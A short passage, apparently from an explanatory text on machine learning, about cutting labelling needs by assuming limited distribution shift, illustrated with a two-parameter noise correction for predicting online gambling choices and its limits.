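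Engineers can also reduce the number of labels needed by assuming that only certain things have changed. Thomas and colleagues' noise correction for online gambling choices, for example, has only two numbers to fit. The formula can only pull predictions towards 50%, so it could not have described people who preferred the worse gamble. Before relying on such a correction, engineers would need enough labelled pairs from deployment both to fit the numbers and to check that people have changed in the assumed way.
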